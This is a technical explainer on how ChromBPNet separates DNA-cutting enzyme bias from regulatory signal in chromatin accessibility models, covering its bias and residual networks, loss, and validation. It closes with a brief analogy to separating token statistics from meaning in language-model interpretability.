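# Separating enzyme bias from biology in chromatin models, and nuisance signal from meaning in language models

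## Why do chromatin models learn an enzyme's preferences along with biology?

ChromBPNet is a neural network that predicts, from DNA sequence alone, how open each stretch of a genome is to proteins. Pampari, Shcherbina and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *ChromBPNet* as a tool for explanation as much as prediction. A biologist trains it on measurements from one kind of cell, then works out which DNA letters its predictions depend on, hoping that these letters control genes.

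Chromatin models are trained on measurements made with an enzyme that cuts DNA. Such enzymes cut some short sequences more readily than others, whatever the biology of the cell, so a network that learns to predict the cuts also learns this enzyme bias. The bias is a nuisance signal, a real and predictable pattern in the data that is not what the investigator wants to explain. ChromBPNet uses a small model to capture the bias and a larger one to capture the rest. Researchers who try to explain language models also face nuisance signals, and the same approach might or might not work there.

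### Open chromatin and the enzymes that measure it

Transcription factors are proteins that bind DNA and turn genes up or down. Each recognises a motif, a short recurring pattern of letters, usually 4 to 25 bases long. Motifs are common in the genome, but in any one type of cell a factor occupies only a small fraction of the sites that match its motif, partly because of how DNA is packaged. DNA winds around protein spools called nucleosomes, each of which takes up 147 bases, and biologists call the DNA together with its packaging chromatin. Some "pioneer" factors can bind closed chromatin and push the nucleosomes aside, while others need DNA that is already open. Open chromatin therefore contains traces of many of the factors active in a cell, and one experiment can map all of it. The alternative, ChIP-seq, requires a separate experiment for each factor.

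The two most common assays, DNase-seq and ATAC-seq, use enzymes that cut DNA mainly where chromatin is open. DNase-seq uses DNase-I, and ATAC-seq uses Tn5, a transposase that also inserts short adapter sequences at the cut. A sequencing machine reads the resulting fragments, and software finds where in the genome each one came from. The end of each read marks one cut, and regions with many cuts are called peaks.

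Tn5 works in pairs and inserts two adapters nine bases apart, so analysts shift the reads from the two DNA strands to align them at the centre of the pair. Pampari and colleagues found that the conventional shift leaves the strands misaligned by one base. A simple network trained on data with that shift learned a distorted version of Tn5's preferred sequence, so they adopted a different shift.

Within a peak, a protein bound to the DNA can shield it from the enzyme, leaving a short gap in the cuts. Biologists call this gap a footprint, and *Global reference mapping of human transcription factor footprints* puts its length at roughly 7 to 35 bases. Footprints are appealing because they could show where a protein binds, almost to the exact base, without anyone knowing in advance which protein to look for.

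A slide deck by Shcherbina, Pampari and Kundaje, in *ChromBPNet*, uses an extreme case to show what can go wrong. Imagine an enzyme that cuts only at the letter C, and give it this stretch of DNA:

ACGAAACAATTGAGATACCAAAGTAAGTAT

There are four Cs among the thirty letters, at positions 2, 7, 18 and 19. Suppose the whole stretch is equally open and no protein is bound to it. The true accessibility is flat, but the measured profile has four spikes, and the ten uncut bases between the second and third spikes look like a footprint. The enzyme's preference can just as easily hide a real footprint. A protein covering the last eleven letters would leave no trace, because the enzyme never cuts there anyway. Real enzymes are less strict, and their preferences depend on several neighbouring letters at once, which makes the distortion harder to spot by eye.

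### The footprint dispute

For some years biologists largely assumed that footprints showed where proteins were bound to DNA. He, Meyer and colleagues (2014) tested this assumption in *Analysis of optimized DNase-seq reveals intrinsic bias in transcription factor footprint identification*. For every possible six-letter sequence, they compared the number of DNase-I cuts with the number of times the sequence occurred, and found that the cutting rate varied more than a hundredfold. They then looked at naked DNA, which has no proteins on it, so any pattern in the cuts comes from the enzyme and the sequence.

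The factor CTCF left a footprint in chromatin that looked clearly different from the cuts at the same motif in naked DNA. The androgen receptor's supposed footprint, however, also appeared in naked DNA and at open sites that carried the motif but where ChIP-seq had found no receptor. The tumour suppressor p53 showed the same pattern. Across 36 factors, the more closely the cuts followed DNase-I's own preferences, the worse the footprint predicted binding. A cruder method, counting all the cuts within a 200-base window around the motif, predicted binding better than the footprint score for every factor at every threshold, except for CTCF at the strictest settings.

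In 2012, Neph and colleagues reported 289 new motifs. Many had near-identical footprints in human and mouse cells, which they took as a sign that evolution had conserved the motifs' function. When He and colleagues examined fifteen of these motifs, they found that the cuts around all of them closely tracked enzyme bias. DNase-I cuts a given sequence in much the same way whichever animal it comes from, so enzyme bias may explain the similarity between species. They concluded that the footprints were poor evidence for the motifs, not that the motifs were false.

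In *DNase footprint signatures are dictated by factor dynamics and DNA sequence*, Sung, Guertin and colleagues (2014) argued that transcription factors that stay on the DNA only briefly leave no footprint, so a missing footprint does not mean the protein is absent. They also argued that the detailed pattern of cuts inside a footprint comes from the DNA sequence, not from the protein touching particular letters.

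The evidence on whether correcting for the bias helps was mixed. Madrigal (2015), in *On Accounting for Sequence-Specific Bias in Genome-Wide Chromatin Accessibility Experiments*, reviewed the conflicting results. Kähärä and Lähdesmäki had found no significant improvement in identifying binding sites after correction, and Raj and colleagues had gained very little from adding naked-DNA data to their model. Adjusting for bias let He and colleagues uncover real troughs at the motifs of two factors, JUN and ZBTB33, but did not improve their predictions of where factors bind. Madrigal attributed the lack of improvement partly to the benchmark, ChIP-seq, which locates binding too coarsely to judge a method that works base by base. The review also showed that Tn5 has sequence preferences of its own, so moving from DNase-seq to ATAC-seq would not avoid the problem.

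Later footprint maps accounted for the enzyme's preferences. Altius' *Consensus digital genomic footprints from ENCODE DNase I data* builds DNase-I's preferences into the cutting rate it expects at each base, and looks for departures from that rate. Yet when *Intrinsic bias estimation for improved analysis of bulk and single-cell chromatin accessibility* averaged the cuts over 4.5 million human consensus footprints, the average still had two spikes inside the footprint, at the same positions as two spikes in the estimated enzyme bias.

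The mixed results make more sense if we separate two uses of the data. Adding up the cuts in a region is enough to decide whether it is open, because the enzyme's preferences mostly cancel out in the sum. Interpreting the shape of the cuts within the region requires knowing what shape the enzyme would have produced on its own. BPNet, the network from which ChromBPNet descends, predicts the total and the shape separately.

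### A network with two outputs

Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021), in *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, built a convolutional network called BPNet to predict where four transcription factors bind in mouse stem cells. Its first layer slides small pattern detectors, or filters, along the DNA, and later layers combine the filters' outputs over increasing distances. For each region, the counts output gives the total number of reads, and the profile output gives their distribution as a probability for each base. Avsec and colleagues reasoned that local sequence should be enough to predict the distribution, but that the total might also depend on information the network lacks, such as the state of the surrounding chromatin. They also included data from a control experiment during training to keep BPNet from learning the assay's biases.

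For chromatin accessibility, Pampari and colleagues began with an enlarged BPNet and no correction. It had 512 filters per layer instead of 64, took in 2,114 bases and predicted the cuts over the central 1,000. Training adjusts such a network to reduce two errors at once. Write k<sub>i</sub> for the number of cuts measured at base i, n for their total, and p<sub>i</sub> for the predicted probability that a cut falls at base i. The profile error is, up to a constant,

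−Σ k<sub>i</sub> log p<sub>i</sub>

and the counts error is the squared difference between log(1 + n) and the logarithm of one plus the predicted total.

The profile error is smallest when p<sub>i</sub> equals k<sub>i</sub>/n, the measured share of cuts at each base. As a rough approximation, suppose the cutting rate at base i is a<sub>i</sub>b<sub>i</sub>, where a<sub>i</sub> is how open the DNA is there and b<sub>i</sub> is how strongly the enzyme favours the letters around it. The best possible prediction is then proportional to a<sub>i</sub>b<sub>i</sub>. The network can learn b<sub>i</sub> because it depends only on nearby letters, which the network receives as input, and the network has to learn b<sub>i</sub> to bring the error down. Nothing in the training separates a from b. The counts output, by contrast, is trained to predict the sum of a<sub>i</sub>b<sub>i</sub> over a thousand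 bases, and in a sum that long the favoured and disfavoured spots should roughly cancel. Enzyme bias should therefore be strong in the profile output and weak in the counts output.

### Reading the network

Checking that expectation takes two more tools. The first is an attribution method, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Pampari and colleagues used DeepLIFT, which comes from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017). DeepLIFT explains the difference between the output for the real sequence and the output for a reference sequence that the user chooses. It works backwards through the network and divides that difference among the input bases, so that the scores c<sub>i</sub> add up to it exactly:

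f(x) − f(reference) = Σ c<sub>i</sub>

The scores depend on the choice of reference, which defines what counts as "nothing there". Pampari and colleagues shuffled each sequence 20 times, preserving how often each pair of neighbouring letters occurs, and averaged the scores over the 20 references. That way a base should not score highly merely because its region is rich in, say, G and C. The counts output is a single number, but the profile output has a thousand, so for the profile they computed scores for each position and added them up, weighting each position by its predicted probability.

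Shuffling does not protect against enzyme bias, though. The sequences Tn5 favours are longer than two letters, so shuffling breaks them up just as it breaks up a transcription factor's motif. If the network relies on a favoured Tn5 site, the letters of that site get high scores.

The second tool, TF-MoDISco, turns millions of such scores into a short list of patterns. Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues (2018) described it in *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)*. As Avsec and colleagues applied it, TF-MoDISco picks out short stretches with high scores, aligns them, groups the similar ones, and averages the scores within each group to give a motif. Older methods look for patterns that occur more often than expected by chance, while TF-MoDISco looks for patterns that the network relied on, which can be different. In the mouse data, 18 of its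 51 motifs came from stretches longer than 40 bases that were almost identical wherever they occurred. Most were copies of old virus-like elements scattered through the genome. A motif based on letter frequencies alone would have included the whole repeat, but the averaged scores showed which short piece of it predicted binding.

### What the K562 network had learned

Pampari and colleagues trained uncorrected networks on ATAC-seq and DNase-seq data from K562, a human leukaemia cell line. They then ran DeepLIFT and TF-MoDISco on 30,000 randomly chosen ATAC-seq peaks, once for each output.

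The motifs from the counts output matched factors that biologists already knew to drive accessibility in these cells, including GATA-TAL, CTCF, SP1 and STAT5A. The profile output came from the same network and the same peaks, but several of its motifs matched no known factor, and the top-ranking ones among these closely resembled the sequence that Tn5 prefers. Known motifs appeared less often and in distorted form. At individual sites, SP1 motifs that scored highly for counts scored lower for the profile, while bases with no apparent function scored highly. A biologist who had only the profile output might have mistaken Tn5's preferences for new regulatory motifs.

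DNase-I bias had a smaller effect. In the DNase-seq network, the two outputs gave similar motifs, and TF-MoDISco found a single DNase-I pattern in the profile scores and none in the counts scores. This is a little surprising, since DNase-I was the enzyme behind the 2014 dispute.

Pampari and colleagues concluded that motifs alone determine total counts and that enzyme preferences have no effect on them. That conclusion is somewhat stronger than a motif search can establish, since a weak or diffuse effect might never form a cluster. The outputs still differ starkly, as expected from the arithmetic of the two errors.

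*Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models* (McAnany, Weilert and colleagues, 2026) later showed the same contamination at a single enhancer, a stretch of DNA that boosts a gene's activity. The enhancer has three motifs for the pioneer factor Zelda, and the data were ATAC-seq from fruit-fly embryos. The method computes a separate score for every pair of input base and output position, and the scores are drawn as a grid. Each Zelda motif appears as a long stripe because it influences cuts over hundreds of bases, about 800 for the middle one. Tn5's preferences act only where the enzyme cuts, so they form a band along the diagonal. In the uncorrected predictions, this band was more prominent than the stripes.

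The networks still performed well in testing. On chromosomes that Pampari and colleagues had kept out of training, predicted and measured total counts correlated at 0.70 for ATAC-seq and 0.71 for DNase-seq. Given one true peak and one background stretch, either network would score the peak higher about 98 times in 100. The predicted profiles came close to the best agreement one could expect, which Pampari and colleagues estimated by randomly splitting the same reads into pseudoreplicates. But Tn5 made the cuts on the held-out chromosomes and in both halves of every split, so learning the enzyme's preferences improves the test score.

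In *DNA-aware evaluation and debiasing of sequence-to-function models*, Cakmakci and Li (2026) trained networks to fill in hidden DNA letters with the help of an accessibility or binding profile. The networks recovered the letters better from profiles predicted by BPNet, or by the much larger AlphaGenome, than from measured profiles, so the predictions contained more information about the DNA sequence than the real data did. Standard scores for profile shape did not account for this gap. The gap also appeared in ChIP-seq data, which involve no Tn5, so it does not measure Tn5 bias specifically. But it does mean that a good fit to the profile is not enough to show what a model has learned from the sequence.

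### The same question for language models

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a vector for each token, called an activation. To interpret activations, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each one as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers usually label it by looking at the text that activates it. A circuit is a set of connected model components that researchers believe carries out a particular behaviour.

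Text also has regularities that can be learned without understanding it, such as which token is present, how common it is, and what usually follows it. A language model has to learn these to predict text well, much as the K562 network had to learn Tn5's preferences to predict cuts. A feature labeled as a concept might then respond mostly to a particular token, and the model's accuracy would not reveal this. Could researchers first capture these token statistics in a separate model, then read features and circuits from what remains?

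## How does ChromBPNet separate enzyme bias from regulatory signal?

To build ChromBPNet, Pampari and colleagues first train a small network, the bias model, on parts of the genome where the enzyme's preferences are almost the only thing to learn. They then fix its weights and train a larger network, the residual model, beside it on open chromatin. The two networks predict the measured cuts together, so the residual model only has to learn what the bias model leaves unexplained. After training, the researchers remove the bias model and interpret the residual model alone.

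### Finding DNA with little but bias in it

The bias model has to learn from DNA where transcription factors don't affect where the enzyme cuts. Closed chromatin comes close to this, because the positions of the few cuts the enzyme makes there depend mostly on the DNA sequences it prefers. Naked DNA has no proteins bound to it, but it gave a less complete correction when Pampari and colleagues tried it.

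To collect background regions, ChromBPNet divides the genome into overlapping windows of 2,114 bases, starting every 1,000 bases, and discards any that touch a peak or a blacklisted region. From the rest, it selects twice as many windows as there are peaks, matching the peaks' G and C content. Open chromatin tends to be richer in G and C than the rest of the genome, so without this matching, the bias model would train mostly on DNA rich in A and T and then be applied to peaks with a different composition.

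Some of these windows still contain open chromatin that the peak-finding software missed, so Pampari and colleagues also filter them by number of cuts. They take the first percentile of the peaks' total cuts, the value that only the weakest one per cent of peaks fall below, and multiply it by a fraction smaller than 1. They then discard any background region with more cuts than the result. If the first percentile is 100 cuts and the fraction is 0.5, the limit is 50 cuts.

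This step is easy to get wrong. The change log for Schreiber's *bpnet-lite*, a compact rewrite of the ChromBPNet code, lists two fixes to this step in version 0.8.0. Before then, if a user supplied both peaks and background regions without specifying which to use for the bias model, the program trained it on the peaks. The filter also used the weakest peak instead of the first percentile, so one odd peak could set the limit for the whole genome.

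### The search for a clean bias model

The bias model is a shrunken BPNet. Its first layer has 128 filters, each 21 bases wide. Four more layers follow, each with 128 filters that look at only three positions, spaced apart. The spacing doubles from layer to layer (2, 4, 8, 16), and each layer widens the view by twice its spacing:

21 + 2 × (2 + 4 + 8 + 16) = 81

After the last of these layers, each position summarises 81 bases of DNA. The profile output runs a filter 75 positions wide over these summaries, so its prediction for a single base can draw on up to 155 bases. That is more than enough to cover the enzyme's preferred sequence, which Pampari and colleagues examined in windows of 24 bases. The counts output averages the summaries and turns the average into one number.

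Once the bias model has trained, they run DeepLIFT and TF-MoDISco on it to see which motifs it learned. If a transcription factor's motif appears in either output, some open chromatin got past the filter. They then lower the fraction, which removes more regions, and train a new bias model. They repeat this until only the enzyme's patterns and some simple repetitive sequences remain. In the paper, the search starts at a fraction of 0.8. In the ChromBPNet FAQ, Pampari recommends starting at 0.5 for ATAC-seq and 0.8 for DNase-seq, and moving in steps of 0.1.

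These networks are small, so training them repeatedly takes little compute. McAnany and colleagues built a similar pair for their fruit-fly data. On one consumer graphics card, they trained the bias model in under seven minutes and the combined model in under ten.

If the fraction is too low, the filter removes so many regions that the remaining ones no longer match the peaks in GC content. The bias model then learns a general preference for A and T that does not carry over to peaks. The problem is the skewed selection more than the loss of data. When McAnany and colleagues trained bias models for another enzyme, MNase, on 1,548 to 10,320 regions, the correction was much the same.

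A preference for A and T is too diffuse to show up reliably as a motif, so the software also calculates the correlation between the total cuts that the bias model predicts for each peak and the measured totals. A correlation near zero is fine, since the enzyme's preferences should not determine how open a peak is. According to *k562 overall report*, a sample quality report from the software, a correlation below −0.3 may mean that the bias model has learned an A and T preference. In that case, Pampari recommends in the ChromBPNet FAQ raising the fraction by 0.1 at a time, as long as no transcription factor motif reappears. The bias model for GM12878, a line of human immune cells, passed with a correlation of −0.16.

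So the fraction has to be low enough to keep transcription factors out and high enough to keep the G and C content right, and a given dataset may have no value that does both. The alternative is to borrow a bias model from another experiment, which is reasonable if the bias comes from the enzyme and the laboratory protocol, not the cell. Pampari advises choosing a model from the same protocol, and among those, the one from the most similar sample or with the most reads. For microglia, the brain's immune cells, Pampari and colleagues used a bias model trained on neurons.

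### Multiplying profiles

The residual model is the enlarged BPNet from the uncorrected tests, with eight spaced layers to the bias model's four. The spacing goes up to 256, so each position summarises 1,041 letters, or 1,115 after the final 75-wide filter. The input is 1,000 + 1,114 = 2,114 letters long so that each of the 1,000 output bases has a full 1,115-letter window.

Take the cutting rate at base i to be a<sub>i</sub>b<sub>i</sub> again, openness times enzyme preference. Let q<sub>i</sub> be the share of cuts that the bias model predicts at base i, and r<sub>i</sub> the share that the residual model predicts. If q<sub>i</sub> is proportional to b<sub>i</sub> and r<sub>i</sub> to a<sub>i</sub>, then the share of cuts that should fall at base i is

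p<sub>i</sub> = q<sub>i</sub>r<sub>i</sub> / Σ q<sub>j</sub>r<sub>j</sub>

The denominator sums over all the bases in the region, so the shares add up to 1. Pampari and colleagues print only the product, but the code in *bpnet-lite* includes the division.

Here is a region of just four bases:

| Base | Bias model (q) | Residual model (r) | Product | Predicted share (p) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
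| 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.16 |

The products add up to 0.19, and dividing each by 0.19 gives the last column. Bases 1 and 3 receive equal shares of the cuts. Base 1 is open but the enzyme tends not to cut there, while the enzyme would cut most readily at base 3 if something, perhaps a protein, weren't covering it. A biologist with only the measured profile would see one tall spike at base 2 and three lower values, and would have no reason to suspect that bases 3 and 4 are protected.

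With a perfect bias model and unlimited reads, a second network would be unnecessary, because dividing the last column by the first set of shares and rescaling returns 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1. But reads are scarce. Suppose the region has 19 cuts, which fall 4, 8, 4 and 3. One extra cut at base 1 adds 1/0.1 = 10 to the quotient, while one at base 3 adds only 2.5, so division magnifies chance variation where the enzyme rarely cuts. The residual model has to find rules that predict openness from sequence across many thousands of regions, rather than dividing region by region, so chance variation in any one region matters much less.

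In practice, neither network outputs shares directly. Each produces a raw score for every base, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into shares by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Write v<sub>i</sub> for the bias model's logits and u<sub>i</sub> for the residual model's. Since multiplying exponentials is the same as adding their exponents, the multiplication becomes an addition:

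p<sub>i</sub> = exp(u<sub>i</sub> + v<sub>i</sub>) / Σ exp(u<sub>j</sub> + v<sub>j</sub>)

### Adding counts

For the total number of cuts, Pampari and colleagues add where the profile rule multiplies:

n<sub>pred</sub> = n<sub>res</sub> + γ n<sub>bias</sub>

Here n<sub>res</sub> and n<sub>bias</sub> are the two networks' totals and γ is a scaling constant. The networks predict logarithms of totals, so the software exponentiates both, adds them and takes the logarithm again. This operation is called log-sum-exp. If the residual model predicts 950 cuts and the scaled bias model predicts 50, the logarithms are 6.86 and 3.91, and the combined output is log 1,000, or 6.91.

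The two rules assume different things about how cuts arise. The profile rule multiplies openness by the enzyme's preference, while the count rule adds a separate set of cuts from the bias model, roughly those that would occur even in closed chromatin. If the cuts did come from two separate sets, the combined profile would be a weighted average of the two profiles, not their product. The inconsistency matters little when the bias model contributes few cuts, as in this example, where removing them changes the logarithm of the count by less than one per cent.

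The constant γ is supposed to adjust for the difference in coverage between peaks and background regions. Pampari and colleagues print it as

γ = exp(mean of [log(n<sub>bias</sub> + 1) − log(n<sub>obs</sub> + 1)])

where n<sub>obs</sub> is the measured total. This looks upside down. Imagine that the bias model predicts 49 cuts in every region and that every region has 499. Then γ is 50/500, or 0.1, and the scaled prediction drops to 4.9, even further from the truth. With the two terms swapped, γ is 10 and the prediction becomes 490. Least squares also favours the swapped version: the constant shift in log totals that best fits the data is the average of measured minus predicted. The printed sign is almost certainly a slip. The code in *bpnet-lite* cannot confirm this, because it has no γ and adds the two totals as they are. The official package does have the step, and saves a scaled copy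 of the bias model as a separate file.

The choice of regions for the average also matters. The residual model's total cannot be negative, so the combined total cannot fall below γ n<sub>bias</sub>. Pampari and colleagues say the average covers the training and validation examples, and they train on ten peaks for every background region. An average dominated by peaks would put that minimum near the total of a typical peak, so the combined model would overestimate many weaker peaks. Averaging over background regions alone would avoid this and still correct for sequencing depth when the bias model comes from another experiment.

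McAnany and colleagues handle the scaling differently in their software, BPReveal. After freezing the bias model, they fit a small "transformation model" to each of its two outputs to match the experimental data as closely as possible. They then freeze the transformation models before training the residual model. BPReveal's *Workflows* guide gives the same order of steps. The advantage is that the transformation models can adjust the profile as well as the total, whereas γ affects only the total.

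### The loss

The residual model trains on the same two errors as the uncorrected network, but the software now computes them from the combined prediction:

loss = −Σ k<sub>i</sub> log p<sub>i</sub> + λ [log(1 + n) − log(1 + n<sub>pred</sub>)]<sup>2</sup>

Here k<sub>i</sub> is the measured number of cuts at base i, n is their total, and λ sets the weight of the counts error relative to the profile error.

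The weight is necessary because the two errors grow differently with sequencing depth. As Cakmakci and Li point out, the profile error equals the total number of cuts times an average error per cut, plus a constant. Sequencing ten times as deeply makes it about ten times as large, while the counts error, which compares logarithms, barely changes. Pampari and colleagues set λ to a tenth of the median total in the validation data, so a median of 500 cuts gives a λ of 50. This keeps the balance between the errors roughly steady across datasets but does not set it to a known ratio. BPReveal's *Adaptive Counts Loss* explains that the fraction of the loss that comes from counts depends on how large both errors turn out to be, which nobody knows before training.

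Pampari and colleagues also shift each peak at random by up to 500 bases during training, but they don't shift the background regions. Training stops when the validation loss has not improved for five passes through the training set, and the software then restores the best saved version of the model.

### Why the residual model does not relearn the bias

The residual model is far larger than the bias model, sees the same DNA, and could easily learn what Tn5 prefers. The loss gives it no reason to. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

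log p<sub>i</sub> = u<sub>i</sub> + v<sub>i</sub> − log Σ exp(u<sub>j</sub> + v<sub>j</sub>)

and differentiating the profile error with respect to one of the residual model's logits, u<sub>i</sub>, gives

n (p<sub>i</sub> − k<sub>i</sub>/n)

This derivative is the predicted share minus the measured share, multiplied by the number of cuts. Training raises u<sub>i</sub> where the combined prediction is too low and lowers it where the prediction is too high. Where the prediction is right, the derivative is zero, so the residual model gets no training signal from that position.

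If the residual model in the four-base example starts out flat, with equal logits everywhere, the combined prediction is the same as the bias model's, (0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3). In closed chromatin, where only the enzyme's preferences matter, the measured shares are the same four numbers, apart from chance variation. All four differences are zero, so the residual model learns nothing from the region, although the region is full of enzyme bias.

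In the open region from the table, the measured shares are (0.21, 0.42, 0.21, 0.16), and predicted minus measured comes to

(−0.11, −0.22, +0.19, +0.14)

Training therefore raises the residual model's logits at bases 1 and 2 and lowers them at bases 3 and 4. The differences disappear when the residual model reaches (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1), which is the openness. Bases 1 and 3 have the same measured share, but training raises the logit at base 1 and lowers it at base 3 because the bias model predicted 0.1 for base 1 and 0.4 for base 3.

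If the residual model also learned the enzyme's preferences, both networks would predict (0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3) in the closed region. Multiplying them squares each share, and after rescaling the combined prediction is about (0.03, 0.13, 0.53, 0.30). This prediction is much too high at base 3 because it counts the bias twice, so the loss goes up and training undoes the change.

The separation depends on freezing the bias model. If both networks could change, the loss would have the same derivative with respect to u<sub>i</sub> and v<sub>i</sub>, since only their sum affects the prediction. Adding any pattern to one network's logits and subtracting it from the other's would leave the loss unchanged. Which network learned the enzyme's preferences would then depend on accidents such as the starting weights and which network learned faster. Freezing the bias model fixes v<sub>i</sub>, so the residual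 model is trained to account for what the bias model leaves unexplained.

The residual model avoids learning enzyme bias only to the extent that the bias model has captured it correctly. If the bias model underestimates how often Tn5 cuts one of its preferred sequences, a difference between predicted and measured shares remains at those sites, and the residual model learns it. If the bias model has learned part of CTCF's footprint from a few open regions that slipped through the filter, a smaller difference remains at CTCF sites, and the residual model never learns that part. In the ChromBPNet tutorial page *Bias model training*, Pampari warns that such a bias model removes the factor's activity along with the enzyme's. This second mistake is harder to catch. A researcher can recognise leftover bias as an enzyme motif in the residual model's attributions, but a missing footprint leaves no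 visible sign there. This is a good reason to inspect the bias model before using it.

### Three asymmetries

The two networks share a design, an input and a loss, so the difference in what they learn must come from how they are set up. The bias model trains on data with almost no regulatory signal, has little capacity, and is frozen when the residual model trains.

The small capacity is probably the least important of these. The bias model has a quarter of the residual model's filters, half as many spaced layers, and roughly a thirtieth of the weights. But transcription factor motifs are at most about 25 bases long, so one fits within the bias model's 81-base view. If small size were enough to keep motifs out, there would be no need to search for a threshold. The narrow view does stop the bias model from learning effects that reach across hundreds of bases, like those of the Zelda motifs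 in the fruit-fly enhancer, and from combining motifs that lie far apart. But the model could still learn a short motif near the cuts it affects, and only the choice of training regions prevents this.

The other two choices, training the bias model on background regions and freezing it, are both hard to omit. A frozen bias model trained on peaks would have learned the regulatory signal too, leaving little for the residual model to learn. If the bias model were trained on perfect background regions but not frozen, it could start learning regulatory signal once the two models trained together on peaks, because training would also update its weights to improve the joint prediction.

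### Taking the bias model away

After training, the researchers disconnect the bias model. The corrected profile is the softmax of the residual model's logits alone. To turn it into an expected number of cuts at each base, users multiply it by the residual model's total. The counts output is the logarithm of one plus that total, so the formula that ENCODE, the consortium that hosts an atlas of trained ChromBPNet models, gives in its model card is

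signal<sub>i</sub> = softmax(u)<sub>i</sub> × (exp(log count) − 1)

DeepLIFT and TF-MoDISco then run on the residual model only. In *bpnet-lite*, Schreiber also advises leaving out the bias model when finding motifs or predicting the effect of a mutation, because the combined model reproduces the experiment, including its bias. As a last check, the software searches the corrected profile scores for motifs. If an enzyme motif is among them, the bias model was incomplete, and the report on the trained pair, also titled *k562 overall report*, recommends switching to a different pre-trained bias model.

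Researchers can score the combined model on held-out chromosomes by comparing its predictions with cuts that a real enzyme made. This doesn't work for the residual model alone, because it predicts the cuts of an enzyme with no sequence preferences, and no such enzyme exists. A good combined score shows that the two networks together account for the data, but the score could be just as good if the residual model had learned some of the enzyme bias, or the bias model some of the biology.

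## How was the separation tested, and what did it change?

Pampari and colleagues had no unbiased enzyme to check the residual model against, so they tested it indirectly. They looked for traces of Tn5 in its attributions, inserted chosen motifs into neutral DNA, and compared models trained on data from two enzymes.

### Motif searches and synthetic DNA

They first repeated the motif search that had exposed the problem in K562, using 30,000 randomly chosen ATAC-seq peaks from GM12878. Tn5 motifs dominated the combined model's profile attributions, but TF-MoDISco found none in the residual model's. It found the motifs of factors known to be important in these cells, in line with those from the counts output. The DNase-I motif also disappeared from the DNase-seq model.

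One of the peaks, on chromosome 20, contains a CTCF site. The measured cuts show no clear footprint there, but the corrected profile has one that fits tightly around the CTCF motif. The corrected attributions also show two motifs for another factor, ZBTB7A, which have weak negative effects. In the uncorrected attributions, these are lost among the letters that Tn5 prefers.

A motif list with no enzyme motifs is weaker evidence than it looks, though. The software already screens for these motifs, so models are kept partly because their lists are clean. TF-MoDISco could also miss a diffuse bias.

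Marginal footprints are a more direct test, because the researcher changes the DNA and measures how the prediction changes. Pampari and colleagues took many background sequences with the same G and C content as the peaks and inserted one motif at the centre of each. They predicted the cuts for each sequence and its reverse complement, then averaged all the predictions. The surrounding DNA differs between sequences, so averaging mostly removes its effects and leaves the effect of the motif. When they inserted the sequences that Tn5 prefers, the combined model's predicted profile changed, but the residual model's did not.

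The same procedure provides a negative control. GM12878 cells do not express GATA factors, so a GATA1 motif should leave no footprint in them. The combined model still predicted a footprint, identical to the one the bias model predicted by itself, while the residual model predicted none. The motif's sequence evidently affects where Tn5 cuts, whether or not a protein is bound there.

K562 cells express GATA1, and the corrected K562 model predicts a footprint at the joint motif of GATA1 and its partner TAL1, so the correction doesn't simply erase whatever happens at GATA sites. Pampari and colleagues found similar cases in all five cell lines they studied. The HNF4A motif, for example, had a corrected footprint only in HepG2, a liver cancer line, which matches where the factor is expressed. CTCF and SP1, which are active in all five lines, left consistent footprints in each. The uncorrected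 ATAC-seq footprints had much the same shape in every cell type, as expected if Tn5 had produced most of that shape.

Researchers can also use the cleaner footprints to study how factors work together. In IMR90 lung fibroblasts, FOS and TEAD motifs six bases apart gave a corrected footprint stronger than the sum of their separate footprints. Changing the motifs' spacing or orientation removed the extra effect. A BPNet trained on FOS ChIP-seq data, which involve neither Tn5 nor DNase-I, also showed the effect only at six bases, so enzyme bias is unlikely to explain it.

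### Two enzymes on the same chromatin

Tn5 and DNase-I prefer different sequences. Li, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *Identification of transcription factor binding sites using ATAC-seq*, explain that two copies of Tn5 bind in opposite orientations, so its motif is a palindrome. The motif is 9 to 13 bases long and centred a few bases into the read. DNase-I's motif is short and lies close to the start of the read. But in the same cells, both enzymes cut the same chromatin. If the correction removes the preferences and keeps the biology, ATAC-seq and DNase-seq models of one cell line should agree better after correction than before.

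The four-base region from earlier has openness (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1). An enzyme with preferences (0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3) gives cut shares of (0.21, 0.42, 0.21, 0.16). A second enzyme with preferences (0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2) gives (0.52, 0.39, 0.03, 0.06). The measured profiles differ, but dividing each by its enzyme's preferences returns the same openness.

Pampari and colleagues measured disagreement with the Jensen-Shannon distance. For two profiles p and q with average m, they define it as

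JSD = ½ Σ p<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub>(p<sub>i</sub>/m<sub>i</sub>) + ½ Σ q<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub>(q<sub>i</sub>/m<sub>i</sub>)

It is 0 for identical profiles and 1 for profiles that never place cuts at the same base. The printed formula lacks the square root that the word "distance" usually implies. The two profiles in the example are 0.12 apart.

For the real test, they took 30,000 random peaks that the two assays share in K562:

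| Compared between ATAC-seq and DNase-seq | Distance |
| --- | --- |
| Measured profiles | 0.81 |
| Predicted profiles, uncorrected | 0.58 |
| Predicted profiles, corrected | 0.26 |
| Profile attributions, uncorrected | 0.15 |
| Profile attributions, corrected | 0.10 |

The distance drops from 0.81 to 0.58 because a model's predictions are free of the chance variation found in experiments. If two experiments each make twenty cuts in an evenly open region of a thousand bases, most of the cuts will fall on different bases, and the distance will be close to 1 even if the enzymes are identical. Only the drop from 0.58 to 0.26 comes from removing the bias models. Attributions for the counts output did not change, which fits the earlier finding that enzyme bias mainly affects the profile.

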